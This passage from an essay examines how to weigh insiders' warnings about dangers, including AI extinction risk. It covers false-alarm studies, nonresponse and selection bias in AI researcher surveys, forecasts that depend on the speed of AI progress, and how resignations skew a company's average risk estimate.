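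Both samples consist of warnings that became famous, and Mazur's covered ordinary health hazards such as pesticides and drugs, so neither shows that an insider's warning has a 60% chance of being right.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They agreed about only four, including the American swine flu scare of 1976 and the sweetener saccharin. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. But they counted a false alarm only if a government had regulated the supposed danger, so they didn't count the false claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism. Their study is good evidence that critics call warnings false alarms too readily, but it gives little indication of how often warnings are mistaken.

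A warning is especially hard to judge if people act on it. If nobody makes a mirror bacterium, there will be no disaster whether the biologists were right or wrong. The warning about CFCs is easy to judge partly because governments acted late, after the ozone hole had appeared. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* suggests that earlier action on CFCs could have cost society less overall. It might also have made Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland look like alarmists. Scientists can sometimes check part of such a warning by safely testing one step of the feared process, as they did when they fed altered bacteria to mice.

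If a warning of extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. The absence of confirmed extinction warnings from the historical record is therefore no evidence that the present ones are wrong.

### Counting the silent and the departed

These problems also affect the percentages that insiders attach to a danger. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, but the survey's *FAQ* reports that 15% of those contacted took part. By itself, the median shows only that about 7.5% of everyone contacted would put the risk at 5% or higher.

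AI Impacts also has good evidence against the suspicion that worried people dominated the survey. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have left in annoyance at the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else. This evidence is less helpful for judging whether the right people replied. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), an earlier survey of 2,652 conference authors, found that respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities. If the same was true in 2023, the survey may have missed many of the people who see the strongest models first.

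How people end up in a sample can matter more than their expertise. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to people who chose to attend a talk on the subject at Harvard. Before the talk, their median answer was between 40% and 60%. Part of the difference may reflect the wording and more than two years of AI progress, but people who attend such a talk are also likely to be worried already. The paper also gives the mean for the AI researchers, 16.2%, which is more than three times their median because a minority gave very high numbers. A journalist who interviews only that minority will get a false impression of the field, even if the interviews accurately record what those insiders think.

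Two people who agree about the danger can also give different estimates because they expect AI to progress at different rates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts forecast the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. Their median forecast was 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly.

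Silence is harder to interpret than a warning. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* argues that silence is revealing when a person would like to make a claim but has to be accurate. If a company would benefit from saying it can control its next model but doesn't say so, it probably doesn't believe it can. An employee's silence about danger is much weaker evidence of safety, because a contract or fear of dismissal could explain it equally well.

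Resignations can change the average estimate of risk within a company even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and the other 80 put it at 2%, for an average of 7.6%. If 15 of the worried ones resign, the average among those who remain falls to 3.6%. A survey of current staff would seem to show growing confidence, although the median would be 2% both before and after the resignations. Interviewing only those who resigned would give an average of 30%. A useful estimate has to include both groups, with some account of how many people declined to answer and what they might have risked by answering honestly.
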